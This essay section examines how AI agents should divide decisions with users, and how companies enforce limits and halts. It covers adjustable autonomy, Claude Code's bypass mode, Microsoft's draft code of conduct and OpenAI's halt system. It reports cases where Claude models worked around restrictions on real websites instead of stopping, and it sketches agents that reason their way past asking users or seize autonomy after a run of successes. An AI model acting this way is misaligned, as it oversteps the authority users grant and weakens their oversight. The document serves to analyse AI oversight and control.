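Researchers studied this problem under the name *adjustable autonomy* long before language models could use tools. Mirsky and colleagues propose reusing *transfer-of-control strategies* from that research, which are rules for when to pass a decision to someone else and what to do if no answer comes. These strategies weigh the quality of each party's decision against the drawbacks of delay and coordination.

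Suppose an agent would choose correctly 80% of the time and its user 95% of the time, and a mistake costs $100. The user's answer is worth $15 on average. If each minute of delay costs $1, the agent should wait for a user who will answer in ten minutes, but not for one who is away for an hour. If a mistake would instead destroy $10,000 worth of work, the user's answer is worth $1,500, and the agent should wait up to 25 hours.

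Real strategies can have several steps, as the HAVEit car's takeover request does. Mirsky and colleagues propose that a modern agent move in a similar way between acting, asking for information, seeking authorization and returning control. The agent would also have to consider uncertain results from its tools, whether an action can be undone, and whether the person is available. They add that asking is useless if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer well. The EU AI Act's rules on competent overseers are based on a similar concern.

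In this calculation, the user matters only as a source of better decisions, so an agent that trusted its own judgment enough would conclude that it did not need to ask, whatever the user had told it. To guard against this, Mirsky and colleagues want users to be able to restrict an agent's tools, resources and scope without specifying every action. They also insist that gaining greater autonomy "should not substitute for respecting the user's chosen limits".

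They make the second point about agents that can predict how their present behavior will affect what people delegate to them later. Such an agent might learn that a run of successes earns it more freedom. They hold that the user must grant this freedom and that a good record does not entitle the agent to take it. This is a principle, not an experimental result. Applied to the arithmetic above, it means that a user's limit determines which options the agent may consider, and is not a cost that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

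### When an agent can do what it may not do

Designers of cars and autopilots can often enforce a limit by leaving out the means to exceed it, such as a link between a collision avoidance system and the controls. Even MCAS only moved the stabilizer in the way its engineers had programmed. But a general agent can write new programs, use websites and look for another method when one is blocked. An agent that is allowed to read a file but not send it to anyone is often still able to send it.

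The rule that authority must not exceed ability does not limit how far ability may exceed authority. Excess ability does little harm in a car, because a motor strong enough to turn the wheel further than permitted will not do so on its own. A general agent, however, can use its excess ability to act outside the authority people have assigned it.

Claude Code's plan mode illustrates the difference. Normally the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available, it does not. Claude is still instructed not to edit, but if it tries to, the edit goes through. The control authority is the same in both kinds of session, but in the second it depends entirely on the model following its instruction.

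Models do not always obey the limits set for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed that summer. Because the report is a collection of cases, it cannot show how often a model behaves this way. It does establish that models sometimes treat a limit as an obstacle to the task, and making it clearer who holds which authority will not prevent this.

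*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's immediate response was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like leaving out the link to the controls, this remedy limits what the models can do, so it works whatever their motives are. It also removes legitimate uses of the web, so a coding agent that cannot download anything is safer but much less useful.

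### Company rules on stopping

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This protects the limits on the control authority people have granted and addresses the kind of behavior Anthropic found. The draft also requires models to accept shutdown, which protects people's change authority, since shutting a model down takes away its whole share of control.

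Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, the protection will depend on how well training makes a model follow the code. A model that worked around other restrictions might work around this one too.

OpenAI's central halt system relies much less on the model's cooperation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a system that can stop the model output of any job within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system protects only change authority, because it lets the company end an agent's work but does not keep the agent within its permissions during that work. OpenAI also limits ability by cutting off live internet access during the training of its most advanced models and having its strongest models continually test the containment.

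A halt order, like every override, works only after someone or something notices the problem. An agent can run many commands in 35 seconds, and stopping it does not recover a file it has deleted or recall a form it has sent. A halt is most useful against an agent that would otherwise run for hours. A company can prevent a single harmful action only with a barrier that is already in place, or a model that stops when it meets a barrier.
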